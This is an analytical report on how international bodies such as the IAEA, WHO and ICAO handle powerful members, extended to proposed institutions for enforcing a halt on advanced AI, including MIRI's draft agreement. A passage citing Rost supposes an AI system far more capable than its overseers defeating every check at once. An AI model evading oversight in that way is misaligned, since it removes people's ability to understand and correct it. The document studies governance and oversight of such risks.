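On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June.

In *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*, Ulyanov (2026) accused Israel of using the resolution to justify the attack. The vote probably did not cause the attack, since Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later said he had ordered preparations in November 2024. But it gave Israel a better argument. Israel claimed that Iran was close to building a bomb, while Grossi said that week that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

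In late June, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi had urged all parties to show restraint without naming an aggressor (IAEA, 2025). This kept him neutral between two member states but lost him the goodwill of Iran, whose permission his inspectors needed.

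Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on a procedure for resuming inspections. Iran canceled it in November after the IAEA's Board passed another resolution, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025). Even so, by February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant still under construction. They had to rely on commercial satellite images for the bombed sites. The Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that the images showed vehicles moving regularly around a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but that the agency could not tell what the vehicles were doing.

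A second war began on 28 February. By June inspectors had access to one of Iran's 22 facilities, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5f* (2026). It was the Bushehr power station, which nobody suspected. In the earlier example, finding nothing at one site in 22 lowers the chance of a secret program from 20 percent to 19 percent.

The strikes also made Iran's refusal harder to interpret. Suppose again that the chance of guilt starts at 20 percent, and that a guilty state would refuse inspection nine times in ten. If an innocent state would refuse only once in ten, a refusal raises the chance of guilt to about 69 percent. But a state that has just been bombed has an innocent reason to conceal where its remaining uranium is. If an innocent state would therefore refuse six times in ten, a refusal raises the chance of guilt to only about 27 percent.

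### The charges of bias and the Western reply

The Board passed two more resolutions on Iran's non-compliance in 2026, one in June demanding information and access and one in September reporting Iran to the Security Council (DW; IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026; ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026).

| Board vote | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
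|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

In June 2026 the Russian ambassador, Mikhail Ulyanov, argued that the attackers were shifting blame onto their victim. He pointed out that the IAEA had all the access it needed to Iran's declared facilities before June 2025. He also accused the resolution's sponsors of exploiting a Western majority on the Board, and observed that the Director General had not asked for a resolution.

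France, Germany, Britain and the United States answered that the Board had deliberated for years before its finding, and that Iran's obligations still applied in wartime (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). In September they added that the IAEA Statute obliges the Board to report non-compliance (UK government, 2026).

Both sides have a point. If reporting is compulsory, the Board should not have postponed it in June, September and November 2025 and again in June 2026. It evidently treated the timing as a diplomatic choice. But Russia's complaint about a Western majority explains only part of the result. The four sponsors had named 11 co-sponsors before the June 2026 vote, so at least six of the 21 votes in favor came from other governments. All three resolutions would have passed even if every abstaining member had voted against them, though none would have passed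 under a rule requiring two thirds of the whole Board, or 24 votes.

The governments disagreed much less about the facts. Ulyanov credited Grossi with trying to be objective, although Russia had joined Iran and China in calling his report legally invalid. Nobody disputes that inspectors have not seen the highly enriched uranium since June 2025. The governments disagree about who is to blame and what should happen next, which are political questions.

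The report to the Security Council has changed little, because Russia and China can veto any penalty (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). At the Board's November meeting, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran had already told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program and demanded that inspection data stay confidential (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). After what happened to UNSCOM, it is not unreasonable to worry that inspection data will leak, though confidentiality also suits a government with something to hide.

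### WHO and China in January 2020

At WHO, the same secretariat gathers the facts, assesses them and declares emergencies. On 31 December 2019, WHO's Beijing office noticed an announcement from Wuhan about pneumonia cases. WHO asked for details the next day, and China replied on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by about then, but the genome became public only on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released it without official permission.

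WHO publicly praised China's openness while its staff complained in private that China was giving them too little data to plan with, according to recordings of internal meetings that the Associated Press obtained and reported on that June. One official said they sometimes got information only 15 minutes before it appeared on state television. On 14 January WHO told the public that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of transmission between people, though a WHO expert said the same day that limited transmission was possible. China confirmed transmission between people on 20 January. WHO's emergency committee split over whether to declare an emergency when it met on 22 and 23 January, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one on 30 January after a trip to Beijing.

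WHO may have praised China to get permission to enter the country, and it did get an international team in during February. But other governments had no way of knowing that WHO's own experts thought the data inadequate. China's control of access had in effect distorted WHO's public assessment as well, whether or not Chinese officials asked for that.

WHO's members asked for an independent review, and a panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, reported in May 2021. The panel concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January and could have warned governments, without waiting for proof, to assume the virus was spreading between people. It blamed the health regulations for slowing WHO down by making it depend on the reporting state for confirmation. It was at least as critical of the many governments that waited through February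 to see what would happen. An earlier declaration might therefore have changed less than WHO's critics suppose.

The panel wanted WHO to be able to publish what it knew without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice. Members amended the regulations in 2024 but did not give WHO a right of entry.

During SARS, WHO had publicly accused China of keeping WHO staff out, even though WHO's legal powers were weaker then. Part of the difference may be that Gro Harlem Brundtland, who led WHO during SARS, had announced in 2002 that she would not seek a second term, while Tedros could still run for one. The panel recommended a single seven-year term, presumably because of such incentives. But China was also far more powerful in 2020, and two outbreaks are too few to separate these explanations.

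China had an even bigger role in the search for the virus's origin. It negotiated the terms of a joint study in early 2021 and supplied half of the experts. The team did not get the raw data it wanted on the first 174 known cases, yet it judged a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely". Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international members, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterpart had accepted a mention of the laboratory theory only if the report recommended no specific studies of it. Tedros, the head of the organization, publicly distanced himself from the team's judgment and said that the theory needed more investigation.

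### Government delegates as judges of Flight MH17

In July 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board, most of them Dutch. Pro-Russian fighters held the area, and safety investigators could not begin recovering the wreckage until November. The Dutch Safety Board identified the weapon as a Russian-made Buk missile. A criminal investigation by the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade. Some of its evidence, including telephone calls that Ukraine had intercepted, came from governments with a stake in the findings.

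In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia at ICAO under the Chicago Convention's rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. The ICAO Council hears such disputes, although its members are delegates who take instructions from their governments. Russia objected that the Council had no jurisdiction, lost on that point in 2023 and withdrew from the proceedings in June 2024. On 12 May 2025 the Council decided that Russia had broken the rule, its first ruling on the substance of a dispute between member states.

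A court would not accept most of these judges. The Convention bars the parties from voting on their own dispute, but it allows their allies and others with a stake in it to vote. Malaysia, which owned the airline and had helped with the criminal investigation, had a seat on the Council. Russia had lost its seat in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine.

The delegates nevertheless seem to have reached the right answer. In November 2022 a Dutch court had convicted three men of murder over the attack, after hearing evidence about where the missile came from. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights, whose judges serve a single nine-year term and take no instructions, also held Russia responsible. But most of the governments on the Council had political reasons to rule against Russia, so we can't tell from the decision what they would have done if the evidence had pointed the other way.

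Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025. Under the Convention, such an appeal suspends the Council's decision until the Court rules. The right of appeal is probably the best protection in the procedure. In 2018 the Council voted by secret ballot, without discussion, to reject objections from four Arab states in a dispute with Qatar. The Court upheld the result two years later based on its own examination of the legal question, but it advised the Council to give reasons in future.

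ICAO can also investigate a case itself. In May 2021 Belarus used a false bomb threat to divert a Ryanair flight to Minsk, where police arrested a journalist. ICAO's investigators reported in January 2022 that the threat was false but that they could not tell who made it, because Belarus had withheld records. After an air traffic controller left the country with recordings, the investigators blamed senior Belarusian officials in July. One witness made up for much of the access that the government had refused.

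### Checking whether separation protects the facts

The IAEA's reports on Iraq and Iran suggest that keeping fact-finding separate from voting does some good. In 2003 the secretariat told the United States that its evidence on Iraq was forged. In 2025, when a Board majority was about to censure Iran, the secretariat told it that there was no sign of a current secret program. Findings that embarrass the strongest members are good evidence of independence, since a captured secretariat would have left them out. But they are weaker evidence if the secretariat publishes them only when the facts are too obvious to hide.

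Separating technical assessment from negotiation could not have helped WHO much in January 2020, because an independent committee would have had the same data from China. The committee might still have been franker about how poor the data were, because it would not have had to negotiate with Beijing. A researcher could look for a similar lack of frankness in other outbreaks by comparing WHO's internal assessments with its public statements from the same day. If WHO is tactful because it needs access, the gap should be largest where it most needs a government's permission to enter.

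A more direct check is to compare old findings with what later comes to light. The Iraq Survey Group did this for the findings of ElBaradei and Blix, and a similar check may soon be possible in Syria. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that a building Israel had bombed four years earlier was "very likely" a nuclear reactor, although Syria had cleared the site and inspectors had seen little of it. Syria's new government agreed in June 2025 to give inspectors immediate and unrestricted access to the relevant sites, as Grossi told the Board. Their findings will show how well the secretariat judged the case despite very poor access. Such checks are rare because they usually become possible only after a government has fallen.

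## Proposed bodies to oversee a halt on advanced AI

No government has agreed to an AI halt, so no halt body has a record to examine. The most detailed design for one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Its governance team published fifteen draft articles with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). The team accepts that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such an agreement.

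### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft limits AI training by counting floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times that many in training. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and smaller ones would not.

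The draft would also require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a prohibited run on unmonitored chips would be very slow.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* allows that it may never have more. The two must agree on policy, the budget and the appointment of a Director-General, who runs a Coalition Technical Body. The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once. The council can also recall the Director-General, and the draft specifies no grounds for doing so. Recall presumably needs both powers, so if the United States wanted to remove a Director-General, as it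 did José Bustani at the OPCW, China could block it. But a second term also needs both powers' agreement, so a first-term Director-General has good reason to avoid offending either.

Each power can also veto anything the Technical Body decides. A veto normally protects the status quo, but a fixed training limit gets weaker every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training as well. If that ban failed completely, the limit would have to fall at the same rate to hold capability where it was:

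limit after t years = 10²⁴ / 3ᵗ

If nobody lowered the limit, after about 2.1 years a permitted run could do what takes 10²⁵ operations today, a scale that GPT-4 was the first model to exceed. To stay as strict as it is now, the limit would need to fall to 10²² after about 4.2 years, a level at which the draft now only begins monitoring. The Director-General can tighten the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. A power that wanted more room for its own companies could therefore veto each reduction instead of having to persuade the other power to raise the limit.

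Only council members pay for the regular budget. If the United States and China split it equally and one stopped paying, the Technical Body would have six months of funding plus any reserves. Its funding would be even more concentrated than at the IAEA, where the same two countries owe 45 percent of the dues.

### Who would verify compliance

The United States and China, rather than the Technical Body, would do most of the checking, each running its own verification effort with its own intelligence services. Training runs that require approval would need written sign-off from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. This arrangement is modeled partly on Cold War arms treaties, in which each side satisfied itself that the other was complying. It protects the findings that matter most to the two powers, because neither has to trust a secretariat that the other might have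 influenced.

It is much weaker for suspected secret sites. A short-notice "challenge inspection" needs the consent of the whole council, so the United States could block an inspection of an American laboratory. Scher and colleagues say they modeled the mechanism on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's council vote to stop it. The consensus rule seems to apply to findings of violation as well, in which case neither power could ever be formally found at fault.

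Other countries would be inspected but would have no vote. They could recommend amendments, which the council need not adopt, and join its debates if invited. The Technical Body must also pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Hans Blix adopted the opposite rule for UNMOVIC, taking tips from intelligence services and giving nothing back, because American spying had discredited the previous inspectors in Iraq. A third country with military data centers could reasonably complain, as Iraq did, that inspections were being used for spying.

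The use of force stays with states. Any member with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence may take "protective actions", which range from sabotage by hackers to military strikes. The draft calls for sanctions and other pressure first, except in emergencies. The council reviews each action afterward, but a council member that had ordered a strike could presumably block a finding against itself.

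In principal-agent terms, the draft has two real principals and an agent with very little autonomy. The Technical Body could hardly pursue its own policy for more than thirty days. It could still do too little, for example by not proposing reductions it expected one power to veto. The larger danger is that the two powers might agree at everyone else's expense, because they can amend the whole agreement between themselves and bind all the other members.

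The AI industry would have opportunities to influence technical decisions. The Technical Body would keep a whitelist of approved training methods and could authorize larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars. Companies would supply much of the information for both kinds of decision. Each member government would also send a representative to the division that decides which research to ban, and could use that representative to protect a favored company.

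### The earlier treaty draft

An earlier proposal from MIRI's researchers was more traditional. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would create an International Superintelligence Agency like the IAEA and the OPCW. It has the same training limits as the later proposal, but its politics are very different.

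| | Earlier treaty draft | Agreement of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China, with room to add others |
| Role of other members | One vote each at a yearly conference, which adopts the budget and elects council members | Recommendations, and debates by invitation |
| Change to the training limit | Majority of the council | Either power can veto it |
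| Challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Both powers must agree |
| Appointment of the head | Two thirds of the council | Both powers must agree |
| Regular budget | All members pay, on a scale based on the UN's | Council members pay |
| Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though it can extend the deadline | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
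| Amendment | Fails if any member objects | Both powers must agree |

The earlier draft gives the staff more room to act and gives more governments a say. The head can create and disband technical divisions and propose new limits, which pass with eight of fifteen votes even if the United States or China objects. Heldt and colleagues found slack in UN institutions that combined extensive internal delegation, a vague mandate and staffing rules that favored the secretariat. The draft delegates extensively and leaves staffing largely open, so slack is a more realistic worry here than in the later design.

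The majority rule would also make it easy to weaken the halt. Every member must accept an amendment to the treaty, but the council could change the training limit by majority vote because the limit counts as a technical detail. If only the quorum of ten council members attended, six could raise the limit. A powerful state that wanted to resume development could focus on persuading a few elected members, who serve for only two years.

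According to the notes to the earlier draft, states might reject it because more centralization requires more trust, and governments may doubt that an agency could stay independent of its most powerful members. The November 2025 agreement deals with that doubt by giving the agency much less to do.

### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

Many people who want international control of AI want something like the earlier draft. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an agency modeled on the IAEA. Under such proposals, the agency would generally set safety standards, check that countries follow them, and spread the benefits of AI. Its principals would be the member states acting together.

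In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for the British think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that the model doesn't suit AI because AI differs physically from nuclear weapons. A bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and leave traces that inspectors can find. AI is mostly software with many uses, and anyone can copy an open model. They prefer staged product approvals, like those of the US Food and Drug Administration, and an international advisory body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They also wrote in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, a claim that is harder to defend now.

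Their objection is strong against an agency that tries to track software but weaker against one that tracks chips, which both MIRI drafts propose. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find data centers with 10,000 or more H100s fairly easily, but think the search becomes quite difficult below about 100.

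After finding the chips, inspectors would still have to tell whether a data center was training a new model or running an old one. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables would in effect limit a cluster to running existing models. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of declared jobs to check whether the results matched. Neither check is as mature as measuring uranium, and a new training method could get around the cable limit.

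*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI equivalents. It rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission, and voluntary company reports as moderately feasible. It gives a low rating to a complete inventory of each data center's hardware, the equivalent of the IAEA's lists of nuclear material, because that needs a central body with the power to require one. An agency that started with only the easy tools would therefore depend heavily on what companies chose to tell it.

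In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) is more worried about enforcement. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran weakened badly after the United States left it in 2018. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 for using chemical weapons, but Russia protected Syria from tougher measures in the UN Security Council. When the United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, no official OPCW investigation followed. Wasil concludes that inspectors can provide valuable facts, but great powers decide what happens next.

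He does not think this makes an agreement pointless. Compliance with most treaties rises and falls, and an AI agreement could still give safety researchers 10, 30 or 50 more years. But MIRI's researchers believe that a single lapse in an AI agreement could be fatal, whereas a lapse in a nuclear agreement may produce one more bomb. The value of an imperfect agency therefore depends a lot on how dangerous one violation would be.

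### States that can switch off one another's chips

Another approach is to give the inspectorate less to enforce by letting states stop one another directly. Scher and colleagues mention three ways to do this, though their draft does not require any of them:

- the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's large chip clusters
- chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licenses
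- governments could move important data centers to third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the agreement

Each state would be its own principal here and would delegate very little. The number of states that must approve a license then matters more than the charter of any agency. Suppose that each state has a 5 percent chance per year of refusing a license for a bad reason, such as blackmail in a trade dispute. If someone proposes a dangerous project, each state has a 20 percent chance of approving it. If the states decide independently, the results are:

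| Approvals needed | Chance per year of a wrongful shutdown | Chance that a dangerous project gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 10% | 4% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 2% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 23% | 0.03% |

A demanding voting rule is very good at stopping dangerous projects, but it lets any one state threaten to shut down everyone else's computers. These computers would still be running existing AI services, so a shutdown would do a lot of damage. The assumption that states vote independently is also optimistic, because allies tend to vote together and all five states might want the same profitable project.

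The body could be captured through the hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, so China might suspect that the United States had a hidden way around the locks, and American officials would suspect the same of Chinese chips. Someone also has to issue the licenses and keep the digital keys, and a small technical office doing this could cause a lot of trouble through carelessness, even with no discretion over policy.

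The technology is not ready either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop controls that would withstand a capable state that feared getting caught. They think fitting these controls to existing chips might take another year or two.

### How the halt would end

Some critics say MIRI's draft has no exit plan. They favor a controlled build-up, in which governments would still restrain the race but would let AI improve as long as developers could show they had it under control. More capable systems could then help with safety research. They argue that a long halt would slow that research and may collapse before it has achieved much. In war games run by some of these critics, such agreements often broke down.

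MIRI's defenders reply that the draft creates a body that can change the rules. They argue that this body can consider a credible safety case once researchers can make one, and that people will know more by then than treaty drafters do now. The notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* add that governments can agree to stop the race without taking the further, difficult step of agreeing on a shared vision for AI. Scher and colleagues doubt that early advanced systems would be safe enough to trust with the research.

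Their paper does suggest conditions for lifting the halt, including a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI reliably do what people intend) with years of success, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. The 2026 conference version by Scher and colleagues also cites a public statement in which tens of thousands of signatories demand broad scientific consensus and strong public support before anyone builds superintelligence.

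The reply is reasonable about technical details, which nobody can settle decades in advance, but less convincing about who decides. The conditions appear in the paper's discussion, not in the fifteen articles, so they would not bind the council. The council could also start lifting the halt without an amendment, because the Technical Body can change the training limit. If neither power objected, it could raise the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ as a technical adjustment. Two governments determined to resume might override even a well-designed exit plan, but the draft contains no exit conditions that other members could hold them to.

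### What is different about AI

The IAEA, WHO and ICAO all have to deal with powerful members, but AI power is unusually concentrated. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A body overseeing a halt therefore needs both states from the start and has to add other countries before long if it is to last.

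Expertise is also concentrated in a few companies. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI developers at roughly 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. WHO can recruit doctors from almost any country, but a halt body would have to recruit many of its specialists from the companies it was restraining. The halt would put some of these people out of work, which would make them easier to recruit but would also give them a personal interest in ending the halt.

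The rewards for breaking or ending the rules are also greater. An AI company could earn enormous sums from a system the halt forbids, and its government might gain a military advantage. Industry and government could easily side together against the inspectors, which is much less likely in nuclear safeguards.

The supervised systems may also be more capable than their supervisors. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that theories of delegation assume the principal can roughly follow what the agent is doing. A legislature can hold a central bank to account because it can read the bank's minutes, question its governor and choose the next one. If the minutes are vague, the other checks still work. But every check depends on legislators, or their advisers, understanding monetary policy well enough to spot a failure. An agent far more capable than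 its overseers could therefore defeat all the checks at once.

If three independent checks each miss a problem 20 percent of the time, all three will miss it only 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³). But if all three rely on the same understanding of the system, and that understanding is wrong 20 percent of the time, they will all miss the problem 20 percent of the time, and adding a fourth check of the same kind would not help.

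Rost's main case is a superintelligent AI that governs people, which no halt proposal recommends. But he argues that the same failure can occur wherever AI systems improve faster than people's tools for understanding them. A successfully enforced halt would stop that gap from growing but leave existing systems in use, and inspectors would probably use some of them to review code and data.

The longer a halt is delayed, the harder it becomes to deal with models already in use. In August 2025, MIRI's researchers judged that existing models were not obviously capable of doing much to advance the creation of superintelligence, so the draft concentrates on training. If existing models can do a large share of AI research by the time a halt begins, the halt will also have to restrict what people do with them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would take more invasive measures, since inspectors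 would have to examine how customers use the models as well as count chips.

Without legal powers, inspectors would depend on the companies for much of this information. Leading developers already publish "system cards", which describe a new model's capabilities, risks and testing. Krawec suggests that they could also report known misuse, the results of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and their participation in outside audits. But she notes that this would need the companies' consent, and that the threat of legislation may persuade them to give it. A company with something to hide could still publish less. A halt body would therefore need a legal right of access, which WHO lacked in China in January 2020.

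### A halt imposed by one actor

The drafts assume that states negotiate a halt. One government with a large enough lead could also impose a halt on everyone else, for instance by controlling the chip supply or sabotaging rival data centers. To reassure other countries, it might hand oversight to an international body with a council, a neutral staff and a published charter, but keep the means of enforcement for itself.

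A body that relied on one government for enforcement would in effect have only one principal, however many states voted on its council. That government could shut down a foreign laboratory that the council had ruled safe, and nobody could make it stop a violation that the council found at one of its own laboratories. The body would therefore be captured in the most important sense, even if its staff were honest and highly competent.

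In Randall Stone's account of informal governance, weaker members of ordinary organizations have some protection because a great power must restrain itself enough to keep them from leaving. A government enforcing an AI halt would have less reason for restraint, because countries that left would still be subject to the halt and it would lose little except their approval. It would have more reason if enforcement depended on something other countries supplied, such as the machines that make AI chips.

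## Which institutional features would protect a body overseeing a halt

A government that imposed a halt alone could write the oversight body's charter itself, but in a negotiated halt several states would write it together, probably with help from officials of existing organizations. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (Johnson and Urpelainen, 2012) found that such officials took part in designing about 65 percent of a random sample of 180 organizations. They had real input into only about 35 of the designs. In about 80 others they merely supported the negotiations, though that count includes unclear cases. Officials had more say where the subject required more expertise, as AI chips would.

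The people who design an international body may favor the organizations they work for. In 1993 wealthy donors wanted a single UN program on AIDS to replace the six run by WHO and five other agencies. All six agencies opposed the plan. The donors threatened to cut the agencies' funding but needed their knowledge and contacts, so they let the agencies design the new program, UNAIDS. The agencies first proposed a board that they would choose themselves. In the final design, 22 states serve on the board in rotation, while the founding agencies have permanent seats.

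Officials of the IAEA and the OPCW know how to run inspections, but AI companies and their contractors hold much of the expertise on AI and might well ask for seats too. Governments could take their advice and refuse them seats. But in Johnson and Urpelainen's model, influence over the design persuades reluctant experts to put in the effort, so experts with less influence may contribute less.

### Eight features and the evidence for them

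A charter can give the body only limited protection. Lall argues that design cannot guarantee an international organization's autonomy, and the two Rome food agencies he compares work very differently under similar rules. A rule is probably most useful when a government would have to break it openly, because other governments can then object to a specific violation.

In the table, "shown" means the feature held up under pressure in at least one real case, and "inferred" means the argument for it rests on reasoning or on evidence from a different kind of body.

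| Feature | Danger it meets | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow mandate, with no duty to promote AI | Sympathy with the industry | Inferred from national regulators |
| Funding paid in advance | Pressure from a payer | Shown for solvency, inferred for findings |
| A single non-renewable term for the head | Favors in return for reappointment | Inferred from courts |
| Limits on moves to and from AI companies | Capture by the industry | Inferred |
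| Duplicate verification by rival states | Capture by one power | Shown between two nuclear powers |
| Published findings | Private pressure to soften a report | Shown in a few cases |
| Separate bodies for facts and decisions | Politics distorting the evidence | Shown in a few cases |
| Scheduled review | Rules that go out of date | Shown for ozone, mixed for aviation |

### Mandate and money

A body that only enforced the halt would have less reason to be lenient with AI companies than one that also had to spread the benefits of AI. The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, for a similar reason. But nobody has shown that the IAEA's duty to promote nuclear energy changed any of its findings.

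The IAEA is also the best precedent against a narrow mandate, because its promise of nuclear technology helped persuade states to accept inspectors. Scher and colleagues' draft offers a different incentive: only members could own AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. States would join to get hardware, and the inspectors would not have to promote anything. However, the draft also lets the inspectors' organization exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology. That power would bring back some of the conflict between promotion and control, so it might be better to give it to another body.

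A narrow mandate can also go out of date, as WHO's old list of three diseases did. And a body with a single job has no purpose once that job is done, so its staff would be judging whether to abolish their own posts.

Funding the body in advance would deny its members the leverage that late payers now have over the IAEA and the OPCW. Ten years of the OPCW's budget would come to about €830 million, which a group of rich states could afford. The nearest precedent is UNMOVIC, the UN inspectorate in Iraq, which was funded from Iraqi oil revenue rather than members' dues. Its inspectors left Iraq in March 2003, and American searchers concluded the next year that there were no stocks of banned weapons, but the Security Council did not close UNMOVIC until June 2007. Governments disagreed about how to wind it up, and because it still had money, they were under no financial pressure to agree.

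Members could pay several years' dues into a trust, which would release one year's money at a time unless three quarters of them voted to stop it. No single member could then cut off the inspectors' funding, but a large majority could still withhold money from a secretariat that had gone wrong. If only two members paid, however, both would have to vote to stop a payment, so the trust would be almost impossible to use against a bad secretariat that one of them liked.

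### The head and the staff

A head who can serve only one term has no need to please the governments that would vote on a second. The panel that reviewed WHO's response to COVID-19 recommended a single seven-year term, but WHO has not tried it. The strongest precedent is the European Court of Human Rights, whose judges served renewable six-year terms until 2010, when governments gave them a single nine-year term to make them more independent. However, a government can focus its pressure more easily on a single Director-General than on a judge, who shares each decision with colleagues.

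A single term would not be enough if the head, like Rafael Grossi, wanted another job that the same governments control. The charter could bar former heads from national or international office for five years and pay them a generous pension during that time. This ban would reduce the number of candidates, since many suitable people are ambitious mid-career diplomats. With a single term, members would also have to keep a poor head until the term ended and could not reappoint a good one. Under such a rule, Mohamed ElBaradei would have left the IAEA in 2001, before the dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes.

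The same logic applies to staff who hope for a job at an AI company. WHO has refused since 2016 to borrow staff from companies, but nobody has measured whether the ban changed its advice. A halt body could not be so strict, because it would have few experts to recruit from. Scher and colleagues think only a few hundred people are critical to frontier AI development. The body could take people from AI companies if they sold their shares and stayed away from their old employer's files, and it could make them wait before going back to a company.

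The body could also pay inspectors not to take jobs in the industry they inspect. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills to other weapons programs. Similar payments could make inspectors less dependent on future employers.

Restrictions on returning to industry make staff depend on the halt body for their living, which gives them a reason to prolong the halt. Staff would also be more tempted to favor AI companies near the end of the halt, when the companies expected to start hiring again. It would therefore make sense to start the waiting period for industry jobs on the day the halt ends, at least for anyone who helped decide to end it.

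### Checking the facts twice, and in public

Duplicate verification has the strongest record of the eight features. In the first few years after the START nuclear arms treaty took effect in 1994, the United States and Russia carried out hundreds of inspections on each other's territory. Neither side had to trust a secretariat that the other might have captured. But Russia suspended its participation in the successor treaty, New START, before it expired (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Verification that depends on two rivals can stop during a dispute, when they need it most.

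Two rivals might also agree to overlook each other's violations, and countries without good intelligence services would have no way of knowing. Rival teams could make the same mistake if both relied on the same company records. An international team working alongside them would help with both problems, though some member countries would suspect it of spying, as Iraq suspected UNSCOM. For AI, these arrangements are still only proposals. A 2026 report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, only recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

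Publication makes it harder for a government to get a finding changed in private. ElBaradei told an open meeting of the Security Council that the Niger documents were forgeries, and after that nobody could suppress the finding. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows, but does not require, the Director-General to publish details if that may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. A Director-General who stayed silent would therefore break no rule. A duty to publish within, say, sixty days would be a stronger protection than this discretion.

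The best argument against publishing inspection reports is WHO's praise for China in January 2020. Staff who know that the inspected state will read every line may leave out some of what they believe. Publication could also be dangerous, because others would learn how to get around the limit from a report explaining how a laboratory got more capability from less computation. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, proposes one compromise for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. Companies could redact sensitive material from the evaluators' reports for a limited time, but the evaluators would keep full editorial control. The letter has more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

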